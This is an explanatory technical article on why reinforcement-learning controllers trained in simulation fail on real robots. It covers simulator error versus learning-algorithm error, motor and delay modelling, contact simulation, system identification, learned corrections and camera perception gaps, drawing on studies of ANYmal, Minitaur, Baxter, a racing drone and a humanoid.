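# Why reinforcement learning policies trained in simulation fail on real robots: simulator error and learning-algorithm error

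## What a model-free agent learns in a simulator, and how it can fail outside it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves at a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores. Roboticists use it to make machines walk, fly and handle objects. They run most of the trials in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings would move, and then copy the finished controller onto the robot. The controller sometimes works at the first attempt, but the robot sometimes falls before taking a step.

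The robot may have fallen because the simulator modeled the world poorly, or because the learning algorithm returned a controller that performed poorly even in the simulator. The two causes also combine, because training tends to find and exploit the simulator's errors. The fall looks much the same in every case, but the fixes have little in common.

### A robot learning to walk

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles at the speed an operator commands. Their set-up is simple enough to introduce the basic terms.

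The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including how slippery the ground is. The agent receives only an *observation*: the commanded speed, the body's velocity, the direction of gravity, the position and velocity of each joint, the agent's own previous output, and 108 measurements of the height of the surrounding terrain. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot its own friction coefficient, a limited form of *domain randomization* (training across simulated worlds that vary at random). The observation doesn't include friction, so the agent has to walk acceptably without knowing how slippery the ground is.

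The agent chooses an *action* based on the current observation fifty times a second. Here, the action is a target angle for each of the twelve joints. A simple feedback controller at each joint converts the difference between the target and actual angles into motor torque. The *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. In this case, as in nearly all current work, it is a neural network.

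The agent receives a *reward* after each action. Rudin and colleagues calculate it by adding nine weighted terms. The main term rewards matching the commanded speed, using the formula exp(−error²/0.25), which gives 1 when the robot is exactly on speed, 0.96 when it is off by 0.1 m/s, and 0.37 when it is off by 0.5 m/s. Other terms penalize vertical bouncing, high torques, abrupt changes of joint target, and collisions at the knees and shanks, and one rewards long steps. Although no term specifies a gait, the policy converged on a trot every time. However, the robot often dragged a leg or held its body unusually high or low until the researchers retuned the weights.

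What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode with later ones discounted. Its expected value for a policy π is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Rudin and colleagues set γ to 0.99. At fifty steps a second, this makes a reward one second away count about 60% as much as an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away about 8% as much. An episode ends when the robot's body hits the ground, so a robot that falls loses all the reward it would have collected afterward.

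The immediate reward is a poor measure of how good an action is. A lurch forward may match the commanded speed but make the robot fall half a second later. Most algorithms therefore train a second network, the *critic*, which estimates the expected return from the current situation, so that the lurch is also judged by the fall it is likely to cause. The critic is used only during training, and only the policy goes onto the robot. Rudin and colleagues deployed the policy without further learning, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer.

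### Model-free learning, with a model underneath

A *model-free* agent updates its policy or value estimates directly from experience, which consists of what it observed, what it did, what reward followed and what it observed next. It does not learn to predict how the world responds to its actions, and it does not plan by working out the results of possible actions before it acts. Gravity and the mass of the robot's legs influence what the agent learns only by affecting its experience.

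A model-free agent trained in simulation still depends on a model, because the simulator is one. Engineers build it from rigid-body mechanics, rules for contact and a model of the motors. The agent uses the simulator only as a source of trials and would learn the same way from a physical robot. The term "model-free" describes the learning algorithm, which doesn't protect the policy from simulator errors because the agent learns from experience that contains them.

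In *Reticulating Splines*, a post for his graduate seminar on feedback and learning, Ben Recht argues that reinforcement learning for robots is still optimal control, the older discipline of minimising a cost subject to known dynamics. The difference, he says, is that people now leave the equations of motion to the simulator instead of writing them down. He says nobody knows how accurate the simulator must be. He cites a driving study in which a crude kinematic model worked as well as a more faithful dynamic one, but he also warns that a model has to be exactly right in certain places, which people usually can't identify beforehand.

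Two model-free algorithms recur in robotics. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which works in rounds. In each round, the current policy gathers a batch of experience. For each action in the batch, the algorithm computes an *advantage* A, roughly how much better things turned out than the critic had estimated. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, while limiting the change. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A). With ε commonly set to 0.2, once an action with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, increasing its probability further does not improve the objective. After a few passes, PPO discards the batch and the updated policy gathers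 a new one, which makes the method *on-policy*. On seven simulated control tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the change. The second score was pulled down by one task on which the policy ended worse than it had begun.

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), as described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), stores each transition in a replay pool and samples from the pool repeatedly during training. It is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from experience collected by earlier policies. Its critic estimates the return of a particular action in a particular state, and the policy shifts towards actions with high estimates. This favours actions whose return the critic overestimates, so SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. Its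 objective also adds αH to the reward at each step, where H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choice of action is, and α is the weight given to that entropy. The algorithm adjusts α during training to hold the average entropy near a target. The agent thus tries to succeed while acting as randomly as it can, which keeps it exploring.

### Why the trials happen in a simulator

The most obvious reason to train in simulation is that these algorithms need a lot of data. To train the policy they put on the robot, Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated ANYmals in parallel for 24 steps per update and made 1,500 updates. That is about 147 million steps, which would take one physical robot 34 days of uninterrupted walking. A single workstation finished them in under twenty minutes. Two years earlier, in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and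 colleagues (2019) had trained the same type of robot with a predecessor of PPO. Their simulator ran roughly a thousand times faster than real time on a desktop computer, and they processed a quarter of a billion transitions in about four hours.

Training on a real robot can also damage it, because a policy in training produces erratic movements. Hwangbo and colleagues point out that the policy may become chaotic without warning, even late in the process. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, add the expense of expert supervision and equipment wear. A simulated robot can fall without damage or expense. An engineer can also start it from any posture and repeat an experiment exactly, which isn't possible with a real robot.

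Simulation is not strictly necessary. Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to train Minitaur, a small quadruped with eight motors, directly on the real robot. It learned to walk on flat ground in 160,000 steps, about two hours, with someone at hand to reset it after falls. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) reports that another small quadruped learned to walk in twenty minutes. But ANYmal's stair-climbing policy took some 900 times as many steps as Minitaur's. The robots, tasks and algorithms all differ, so this ratio can't be used to compare PPO with SAC, but it gives a rough idea of how much training experience a researcher gives up by leaving the simulator.

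### The reality gap and the performance gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that people often call the "sim-to-real gap". One is the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real environments. Its dynamics part is the average mismatch between the next state the simulator predicts and the one that actually follows, taken over the states and actions that occur in reality. Its perception part compares simulated and real sensor readings in the same way. The reality gap also includes errors in the motors and their control electronics.

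A policy's *performance gap* is the difference between its return in simulation and its return in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, but the sign is useful because it distinguishes a policy that does worse on the robot than in simulation, which is a problem, from one that does better.

Hwangbo and colleagues report a small gap of this kind, measured in speed rather than return. When commanded to run at 1.6 m/s, ANYmal reached 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s on the ground. Rudin and colleagues found a more troublesome gap in robustness. Their robot built its terrain map from laser scans, and the map was far from perfect. The policy was less robust than in simulation, mainly at high speed, so they capped the commanded speed at 0.6 m/s.

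How does the first gap produce the second? A lemma in *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for one fixed policy and deterministic dynamics. If the simulated reward is never off by more than ε_rew, and the simulated next state never by more than ε_dyn, then

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ ε_rew/(1−γ) + C·ε_dyn

C = γL_r(1+L_π) / [(1−γ)(1−γL_f(1+L_π))]

L_r, L_π and L_f measure how sharply the reward, the policy's action and the next state change when their inputs change a little. With γ at 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ) is 100, so small errors at each step can add up to a large error in return. The proof requires γL_f(1+L_π) to stay below 1, which at that γ means that robot and policy together may amplify a small disturbance by at most about 1% per step. A robot about to topple amplifies disturbances far more than that, so the formula is not a guarantee for walking. L_π still matters there,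 because the same simulator error can cause a much larger error in return with a twitchy policy than with a smooth one.

### Splitting the loss into three

Call the best policy for the real robot P and the policy that training returned L. The loss that matters is the real return that the robot misses by running L instead of P. Adding and subtracting the two simulated scores splits it up:

J_real(P) − J_real(L) = [J_real(P) − J_sim(P)] + [J_sim(P) − J_sim(L)] + [J_sim(L) − J_real(L)]

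This equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds whatever the scores are. The first and third brackets each compare one policy with itself across the two environments, so they measure simulator error and would both be zero if the simulator were perfect. The first is positive when the simulated score of the good policy, P, is too low. The third, the signed performance gap of L, is positive when the simulated score of the learned policy is too high. The middle bracket compares the two policies within the simulator. It is positive when L scores worse than P even there, which means that the learner missed a better policy that was available to it.

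All four scores use the same reward, so the split does not capture errors in the reward itself. If the reward is badly specified, the robot can earn a high return in reality too and still behave in ways its designers never wanted. A robot can also pursue the wrong goal competently, for example by walking steadily to the wrong place. This problem is distinct from both a badly specified reward and the failures discussed here, in which the robot's skill breaks down.

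Two invented cases show what the split is good for.

| | J_real(P) | J_sim(P) | J_sim(L) | J_real(L) | Loss, term by term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 90 | 85 | 95 | 40 | 5 − 10 + 55 = 50 |
| Case B | 90 | 85 | 50 | 45 | 5 + 35 + 5 = 45 |

The two cases look similar on the robot, with scores of 40 and 45 out of a possible 90. In case A, training appeared to succeed because L beat the best real-world policy by ten points in simulation, but L scored 55 points lower on the robot than in simulation. A stronger learning algorithm would not obviously help and might make things worse. In case B, the simulator is fairly accurate for both policies. Its errors account for only 10 of the 45 lost points, and the other 35 were already missing in simulation.

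Even with the −10 in case A, the learner may have missed a better policy in the simulator, such as one that scores 120 there. The *training shortfall* is the simulator score of the best policy there minus that of L. It is always at least as large as the middle term, because the simulator's best policy scores at least as high there as P does. Muratore and colleagues use a similar measure, the optimality gap, which is the best expected return across a distribution of simulated worlds minus the candidate policy's expected return. They estimate an upper bound on this gap from samples and use it to decide when to stop training.

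Nobody knows P, so the third term is the only one that a team can measure directly, by running L in the simulator and on the robot. But the arithmetic holds for any two policies, so an existing controller can stand in for P. Hwangbo and colleagues had the best hand-designed controller for ANYmal. Given the same commands on the same robot, it missed the commanded speed by 0.231 m/s on average, and the learned policy missed it by 0.143 m/s. With the hand-designed controller in place of P, the loss, measured in speed error, is negative. Running both controllers in the simulator as well would supply the missing scores.

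Real experiments seldom separate the terms as cleanly as the table, but some come close. Rudin and colleagues kept the simulator fixed and changed the learner. When they simulated so many robots at once that each contributed only a short stretch of experience per update, the return dropped sharply. The critic also cannot foresee when an episode will end because time has run out, and letting it estimate the reward that would have followed raised the return by roughly 10 to 20%. Both losses are training shortfall, which more accurate physics would not have recovered.

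Conversely, Hwangbo and colleagues kept the training procedure fixed and replaced the simulator's model of the motors, once with an idealised model and once with an analytical one that they had spent more than a week tuning. Both resulting policies presumably walked in the simulators where they were trained. On the robot, the limbs shook violently, and neither policy could take a single step without falling.

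## Motors, delays and contacts that simulators get wrong

The motor model that left ANYmal shaking can seem like a minor part of the simulator. Hwangbo and colleagues suspect that the two failed versions got the delays wrong.

A policy outputs a list of numbers, which pass through a computer, a cable, a microcontroller, power electronics, a motor and usually a gearbox before the robot moves and pushes against something. Aljalbout and colleagues use the term "actuation gap" for the mismatch between the motion a policy commands and the motion that follows. They point out that this gap can dominate a robot's behaviour even if the simulator models everything else perfectly.

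### From the network to the microcontroller

*Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) documents nearly all of the path from policy to motors on Minitaur, a small quadruped robot. The policy ran on a small onboard computer, which sent target positions over a serial line to a microcontroller. The microcontroller read the sensors and ran a fast feedback loop for each of the eight motors. The computer's operating system gave no timing guarantees, so the policy's loop ran at a rate that varied between 150 and 200 times a second.

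In Bullet, the physics engine Tan and colleagues used, motor commands took effect immediately and the sensors reported the result immediately. To measure the real delay, they sent a motor a voltage spike lasting one time step and timed how long the resulting twitch took to appear in the sensor readings. The delay was 3 milliseconds (ms) for the microcontroller's loop and typically 15 to 19 ms for the policy's loop. They then added the delay to the simulator by storing past observations and giving the policy an old one.

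Robots can also lose messages. Many respond to a long interruption by weakening their commands and gradually stopping. Simulators almost never include this behaviour, so a robot may freeze or jerk in ways that never occurred in training.

Delay makes the learning problem itself harder. Haarnoja and colleagues note that delays and contacts make Minitaur's dynamics non-Markovian: the latest sensor reading and the next action don't determine what happens next, partly because earlier commands have yet to take effect. A common workaround is to give the policy recent history as well. Hwangbo and colleagues' policy, for example, receives a short history of joint errors and speeds.

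### How much delay a controller can bear

A few milliseconds sound harmless, and a simple example shows when they are not. Let x be an error, such as the angle between a joint and its target, and let a controller reduce it at a speed proportional to its size:

dx/dt = −k·x(t)

With fresh readings, the error shrinks smoothly for any positive k, and a larger k is always better. Now let the controller use a reading that is T seconds old:

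dx/dt = −k·x(t − T)

The controller now keeps pushing against an error that it has already partly removed. In the borderline case, the swings neither grow nor die out. If x = cos(ωt), the left side is −ω·sin(ωt) and the right side is −k·cos(ωt − ωT). These are equal when ωT = π/2 and ω = k, which gives kT = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die out if kT is below this value and grow if it is above.

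With k = 20 per second, the controller becomes unstable when the delay T exceeds 79 ms. At 40 ms, kT is 0.8 and the controller is stable but oscillates. A steady initial error of 1 overshoots to −0.30, returns to about +0.09, and then settles. At 90 ms, kT is 1.8 and each swing is about a fifth larger than the one before. On a robot, the swings grow until the motors reach their limits or the robot falls.

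Halving k to 10 makes the 90 ms controller stable again but slows its corrections. Training in a simulator without delay gives an agent no incentive to make slower corrections, because the simulator never penalizes fast ones. Tan and colleagues describe how a policy that was stable in simulation starts to oscillate on hardware, then diverges and fails.

For Minitaur, the formula gives a limit on k of about 83 per second for the 19 ms loop and about 520 per second for the 3 ms loop. The true limits are lower because a leg has inertia and a motor adds its own lag. Still, the difference between the two loops shows why engineers leave the fastest corrections to the microcontroller and have the policy choose targets for it.

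### The controller between the policy and the motor

The microcontroller sets the motor's voltage from the difference between the target and actual angles, minus a term for speed. Bullet's built-in controller uses almost the same equation, but it chooses the torque so that the angle and speed at the end of the time step satisfy it. A real controller has only the present values. High gains, meaning strong reactions to small errors, can therefore be stable in Bullet but make the real motors oscillate.

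Commercial robots add complications that buyers often can't inspect. Aljalbout and colleagues list hidden filters, limits on how fast commands may change, and protective logic that overrides commands. The power electronics add hundreds of microseconds of delay, round commands to a limited number of levels, and ignore very small commands. As a result, a policy that needs fine movements may jitter or stall near zero speed.

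Open firmware makes it possible to simulate a drone's low-level controller accurately. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a policy called Swift to race a quadcopter whose low-level controller was the open-source program Betaflight. They reproduced Betaflight's peculiarities in simulation. For example, when its commands exceed what the motors can deliver, it scales all four motor signals down together and prioritizes rotating the drone correctly. They took the controller's gains from its logs, and their simulation predicted individual motor commands to within 1%.

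### Torque, gears and the battery

Many simulators assume that a motor delivers whatever torque the controller requests, instantly. The textbook model of a direct-current motor is already more restrictive:

torque = K·I,  I = (V − K·speed) / R

K is a constant of the motor, I the current, V the supplied voltage and R the electrical resistance. The term K·speed is the voltage a spinning motor generates against the supply, which leaves less torque available the faster the motor turns.

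Tan and colleagues simulated the Minitaur robot's motors with a model in which torque rises in proportion to current. Controllers that worked in this simulation failed on the real robot, which sank to the floor or did not lift its feet. In a real motor, torque stops rising in proportion to current when the current is high. After they replaced the model's straight line relating torque to current with a curve made of several straight segments, the simulated motor followed a test movement just as the real one did.

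*Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) reproduced the failure in a sim-to-sim test, in which researchers train a policy in one simulation and test it in another that stands in for reality. A simulated Minitaur trained with the straight-line model tended to sink to the ground when the curve replaced it, even though training had randomized 25 physical parameters. Randomizing those parameters evidently did not prepare the policy for a change from the wrong equation to the right one.

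By the same motor equation, a draining battery reduces the maximum torque, especially at high speed. Minitaur's battery voltage ranges from 16.8 down to 14.0 volts. That drop reduces the maximum torque by 17% when the motor is at standstill. When the motor is turning fast enough to generate an opposing voltage of 10 volts, the voltage left to drive current falls from 6.8 to 4.0 volts, and the maximum torque falls by 41%. A policy trained at full voltage may therefore stand normally on a low battery but fail when it has to swing a leg quickly.

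Few simulators model the battery, because its voltage depends on load, temperature, age and recent use. Kaufmann and colleagues had to model it because their drone's electronics did not regulate propeller speed, so the same command spun the propellers more slowly as the voltage fell. Lift grows with the square of propeller speed, so a 10% drop in speed reduces lift by 19%. Their model estimates the motors' power draw, then uses it to compute the battery voltage and, from that, the propeller speed.

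Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, but most legged robots have gearboxes. Gears add friction, flex and backlash, the free play a gear crosses when it reverses. ANYmal's joints also contain a spring, a design called a series elastic actuator. The spring protects the robot from impacts and allows accurate torque measurement, but the joint's response time depends on the size of the movement. A model with one fixed delay can't be right for both small and large movements, which helps explain why tuning did not fix the analytical model. An earlier model of such an actuator, by Gehring and colleagues, had nearly a hundred parameters.

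### Bodies, contacts and the time step

Most simulators treat the robot's body as perfectly rigid parts connected by ideal joints, but real parts bend and vibrate under load. How much this matters depends on the robot. Hwangbo and colleagues considered the rigid model a close match for ANYmal, which has stiff links and good ball bearings, so they kept it and concentrated on the motors.

Contact is harder to simulate because rubber deforms, friction changes with sliding speed, and a foot can stick, slip and lift off within a fraction of a second. Simulators usually approximate friction with Coulomb's law, under which two surfaces don't slip as long as the sideways force is no greater than μ times the force pressing them together, where μ is the friction coefficient. Some simulators simplify further by replacing the circle of allowed sideways forces with a polygon. If the polygon is a square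 whose corners lie on the circle, the simulated foot slips in the worst direction at 71% of the force Coulomb's law allows.

The simulator also has to model how the ground stops the foot. It can treat the ground as a stiff spring with a damper, but then the time step matters. A simulator computes the forces at one instant, holds them constant for a short time Δt, updates speeds and positions, and repeats. With the integration scheme common in physics engines, a mass m on an undamped spring of stiffness K stays stable only if Δt is less than 2√(m/K). For a foot of 0.1 kg on ground that yields 1 mm under 100 newtons, the limit is 2 ms. With a longer step, the simulated foot gains energy at every bounce. The engineer can shorten the step, which slows training, or soften the ground, which lets the feet sink in and changes the timing of every push.

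Hwangbo and colleagues used a solver that treats contacts as hard and enforces Coulomb's friction law in every direction. It computed about 900,000 time steps a second for the simulated quadruped on an ordinary desktop computer, so an accurate solver isn't always slow. Small errors remain, though, and walking amplifies them. If a foot touches down slightly early, it also starts pushing early, and the robot begins its next stride in a different posture. Tan and colleagues say this is why the reality gap is so much worse for agile walking than for smoother tasks.

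Aljalbout and colleagues consider accurate contact simulation crucial for tasks such as grasping and assembly, because a policy trained with crude simulated contact may grip an object incorrectly and let it slip.

### Which errors mattered on Minitaur and Baxter

One of the clearest tests of which errors matter also used Minitaur. Tan and colleagues compared three groups of trotting controllers. The first trained in the original simulator, with Bullet's motor model and no delay. The second trained in the same simulator with random pushes to make the controllers more robust. The third trained with the pushes, the new motor model and the measured delays. For each group, they trained 100 controllers with PPO, using different settings and seeds (the numbers that fix a training run's random choices). They then picked the three from each group with the highest simulated returns and ran each one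 three times on the robot.

The chosen controllers all did well in simulation, but on the robot the first two groups did badly and only the third performed about as well as it had in simulation. Controllers trained without the motor model or without the delay did not work on the real robot, so both additions were necessary. Tan and colleagues left nearly all of Bullet's contact settings at their default values throughout, which shows that the controllers could trot without a better contact model. Contact errors may still have hurt performance, since they never varied the contact model by itself.

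When the agent was free to choose its own gait, the better simulator also changed what it learned. In the original simulator, it learned only a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. In the improved one, it learned to gallop at 1.34 m/s, and the real robot galloped at 1.18 m/s. Tan and colleagues suspect that Bullet's default motors were too heavily damped for agile movement. If so, the original simulator's errors made the slow walk look better than it was and made a good gait look too poor to learn. The trotting controller, by contrast, was faster on the real robot (0.60 m/s) than in simulation (0.50 m/s).

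A year earlier, *Reinforcement Learning for Pivoting Task* (Antonova, Cruciani and colleagues, 2017) described a similar problem with a robot arm. Baxter, an inexpensive two-armed robot, had to rotate a tool to a chosen angle while holding it between two fingers. It did this by swinging its arm and loosening or tightening its grip so that the tool turned by its own inertia. Baxter's fingers took 80 ms to reach a commanded distance. If we treat this as a pure delay, it would be slightly too long for the controller with k = 20.

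The simulator combined one equation of motion for the gripper and tool with a textbook friction formula. It added random delays of up to 10% to the arm and finger actions and 10% noise to the friction. On the robot, the policy brought the tool to within 3° of the target in 28 of 30 trials. It succeeded in 25 of 30 trials with a second tool, made of a different material, that it had not trained on.

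In *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, Antonova and Cruciani (2017) report that policies trained in V-REP, a general-purpose simulator with a reputation for high fidelity, failed completely on the robot, swinging the tool in random directions and dropping it. They blame V-REP's oversimplified model of how the robot carries out a command, and conclude that a simple simulator designed for learning can outperform high-fidelity ones. Their evidence for this is limited. They name only one rival simulator, don't say how often policies trained in it failed, and don't report testing their own simulator without the delays and noise. Their simulator also differed from V-REP in ways other than how it modeled control, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Their finding still fits well with the Minitaur results, where removing the delay alone made the controllers fail.

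Friction did not have to be modelled as precisely as expected. In simulated tests with friction at 250% to 500% of the training value, the policy still reached the target 40% of the time.

### System identification

Engineers can correct all of these errors directly by measuring the robot and adjusting the simulator to match, which they call *system identification*. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur apart, weighed and measured every piece, found each centre of mass, and ran experiments to measure motor friction. They estimated each part's resistance to rotation by assuming its material was uniform. If engineers don't want to dismantle a robot, they can record its movements, replay the same commands in the simulator with many different parameter values, and keep the values that best reproduce the recording.

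This method can find the right value only for a parameter that is in the model. A linear motor model can't match Minitaur's curve at any motor strength, and the strength that best fits one set of movements may fit the next poorly.

Some parameters also can't be determined separately from a recording of the robot's motion. If every part of a robot were 10% heavier and every motor and joint-friction force 10% stronger, the robot would move exactly as before. A simulator with these wrong values would still match the recording, and the error would show only when the robot picked up a load that wasn't also 10% heavier. Torque measurements would reveal the error, but Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) note in *ASAP* that many widely used robots can't provide them.

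Finally, a robot's physical properties change over time as motors weaken with wear, joints loosen, and batteries age. A policy may tolerate considerable change. Hwangbo and colleagues used theirs unchanged for more than three months, during which ANYmal gained about 2 kg of equipment and received a new drive with a spring three times as stiff.

### Learning the motor from data

When the actuator equation is wrong, engineers can train a neural network to replace it. Hwangbo and colleagues did this for ANYmal's joints and simulated the rest of the body with ordinary physics. Their actuator network takes a joint's current position error and speed, along with their values 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier, and predicts the torque. It learns the combined effect of the delays, firmware, gears and spring, so nobody has to model them separately.

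Collecting the data took less than four minutes. A simple controller moved the feet up and down in waves of 5 to 10 cm, at 1 to 25 cycles a second, while somebody disturbed the robot by hand. The twelve joints are identical, so their data could be pooled, and recording each joint 400 times a second gave more than a million samples in total. The wide range of frequencies was essential, because networks trained on a narrower range made the simulated robot oscillate unnaturally even during policy training.

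On held-out recordings of the same kind, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres (Nm), against 3.55 Nm for a model of an ideal motor that responds instantly. On recordings of the finished walking policies, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74 Nm. ANYmal's joints used 8.2 Nm on average while following commands, so the ideal model's error was about 70% of the average torque. Both models did worse on the walking data than on the waves. Any learned model can lose accuracy in this way, because the policy will sooner or later move in ways that the model's training data did not cover.

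The method requires a robot that can measure torque at its joints, and the network models each joint independently. Hwangbo and colleagues expect trouble with hydraulic robots in which several joints share a pressure reservoir, because moving one joint then affects the others.

### Learning a correction for the simulator

A *residual model* keeps the simulator and learns only the difference between the simulator's predictions and reality. Kaufmann and colleagues needed one because the airflow around a fast drone is too complicated to compute at every step of training. They first trained Swift for 100 million steps in simulation, then flew it around the track three times, for about 50 seconds, while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They calculated the difference between the real and simulated acceleration at each moment of these flights. In a new situation, the model corrects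 the simulator by the average difference from the five most similar recorded moments. They then trained the policy for another 20 million steps with this correction and a second one for errors in the drone's estimate of its own position.

Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time of the event, half a second faster than the best human time. The races show that the whole system works, but not how much the acceleration correction contributed.

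Kaufmann and colleagues addressed that question only in simulation. They trained rival controllers on simplified physics and tested them with realistic aerodynamics, realistic position errors, or both. None of the rivals completed a lap, including one trained with randomized physics and one that followed a precomputed optimal path, while Swift finished in every condition. Kaufmann and colleagues say the comparison is not entirely fair, because only Swift had been able to use real flight data. They also repeated the correction with data from the improved policy and gained almost nothing, so one round seems to have been enough on that track. The errors depend on the drone, the track and the surroundings, so a new venue would probably need new flights.

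Kaufmann and colleagues' acceleration model corrects what the simulator puts out. Gao and colleagues instead correct what goes in. They trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.35 m tall with 23 controllable joints, to imitate athletic movements filmed on video. They recorded the real robot performing some of them and then replayed its commands in the simulator, where the simulated robot soon drifted away from the recorded motion. A second policy, trained with PPO, learned to adjust each command so that the simulated robot ended up where the real one had. If the simulator's leg motors are too strong, for example, the second policy learns to weaken the leg commands. The corrected simulator is

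next state = f_sim(s, a + Δ(s, a))

where f_sim is the original simulator, s the state, a the action and Δ the learned adjustment. Gao and colleagues then froze Δ, trained the imitation policy further in the corrected simulator, and removed Δ before running the policy on the robot.

They compared this with the alternatives in sim-to-sim tests, training in the simulator Isaac Gym and using two others, Isaac Sim and Genesis, in place of reality. The table gives average position errors in millimetres. The first column is the difference between a replayed movement and the original after one second, and the others are the finished policy's errors in imitating the hardest movements.

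| Correction to the training simulator | Replay, Isaac Sim | Hard movements, Isaac Sim | Hard movements, Genesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 148 | 175 |
| System identification | 77.6 | 165 | 186 |
| Learned correction of the next state | 68.1 | 137 | 190 |
| Learned correction of the action | 37.9 | 129 | 129 |

System identification brought the simulator slightly closer to its target but made the policy worse on the hard movements, though on easy movements in Genesis it reduced the error from 140 to 127 mm. The learned next-state correction also made the replay more accurate, but the resulting policy completed only two-thirds of the hard movements in Isaac Sim. A more accurate replay evidently doesn't guarantee a better policy, because further training takes the policy away from the recorded movements.

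Correcting the action may be more reliable because the adjusted command still goes through the simulator's physics, so the simulated robot can't end up in an impossible position. This also limits the method, because no adjustment to the joint commands can reproduce a gust of wind against the torso.

The evidence from the real robot is narrower. Training the full correction would have taken more than 400 recorded movements, and the vigorous motions overheated the motors and broke two robots during data collection. Gao and colleagues therefore used only 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage is especially hard to simulate. This reduced the error from 61 to 50 mm on a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm on a one-legged balancing pose that was not in the correction's training data. They tested only these two movements on the robot and compared the result only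 with the uncorrected policy, so they have shown the advantage over system identification only in simulation.

### What is standard now

Tan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simulator needs realistic motors and delays, and Aljalbout and colleagues now treat this as routine. Their general recipe is to model everything relevant to the task, reduce the known errors, train in a way that tolerates the remaining ones, test on the robot, adjust the simulator to match, and train again. They say it is common to measure the delay and control frequency along with masses and friction, and they see a recent trend towards repeating these measurements after each round of tests on the robot.

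They also recommend reducing the mismatch at its source. The same control software, with the same filters and update rates, should run in simulation and on the robot. A faster low-level controller can absorb disturbances before they reach the policy, and some mechanical designs are easier to simulate. Changing which actions the policy can choose can also help. Baxter's gripper could not reliably reach an exact finger distance, so Antonova and colleagues had the policy choose only whether to open or close it.

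Motor modeling is still an unsolved problem. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) tries to increase running speed by improving the motor model, eight years after Minitaur's gallop. The faster a robot moves, the closer its motors come to their voltage and torque limits, where the simple equations are least accurate and collecting test data strains the robot most.

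## Cameras and other sensors that behave differently on the robot

A policy can fail on a real robot even if the simulator models motors and contacts well, because the policy acts on sensor readings and the simulated readings may be wrong. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) separated errors in simulated motors and contacts from errors in simulated sensor readings. They trained a 16-joint robot hand to move an object between its fingers into one requested pose after another. For each of four objects, they made two policies. One received the object's position and orientation from a motion-capture system, which tracks markers on the object with eight external cameras. The other received only depth images from a camera on the wrist, in which each pixel gives a distance.

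With motion capture, the policies did at least as well on the real hand as in simulation, reaching 89% to 99% of their goals depending on the object, so the simulated physics was evidently accurate enough. With the wrist camera, the policies for a lightbulb and a rubber duck also matched simulation. But success fell from 90% in simulation to 54% on the robot for a knife, and from 84% to 50% for a wineglass.

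The depth policy also outputs an estimate of the object's pose, which Chuang and colleagues compared with motion capture. For the knife and the wineglass, the estimated orientation was wrong by more than 45° in just over a fifth of the real readings. In simulation, errors that large occurred in 5% of readings for the knife and 0.1% for the wineglass.

This is the *perception gap*, the sensing part of the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues write it as

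G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(·|s) ‖ O_real(·|s) ) ]

O(·|s) is the probability distribution of sensor readings in state s, and D measures how much the simulated and real distributions differ. The gap depends on which states occur, so the same camera model can have a small gap when the object is a duck and a large one when it is a wineglass.

### What cameras and motion sensors get wrong

Aljalbout and colleagues list effects that fast simulators leave out of colour images, such as lens flare, colour fringes and the way moving objects look skewed when a camera records an image row by row. A network trained on rendered images can learn to rely on patterns that real images lack.

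Depth images avoid some of these problems but have their own. Many depth cameras use two lenses and compare where the same point appears in each image. If the lenses are a distance b apart, the focal length is f pixels, and the point shifts by d pixels between the images, its distance is z = f·b/d. If a camera with f = 400 and b = 5 cm underestimates the shift by a quarter of a pixel, a surface 1 m away appears about 1.3 cm too far away, and one 2 m away about 5 cm too far. The error grows with roughly the square of the distance.

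Matching fails altogether where a surface is visible to only one lens or has no texture, leaving a hole in the camera's depth image. Sun, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Now You See That*, reproduced these holes for a walking humanoid by rendering both views in simulation and deleting pixels where the two disagreed. This was one of eight operations they applied to the simulated images. *DAWN* (2026) reports a resulting gain of 56 percentage points in success rate.

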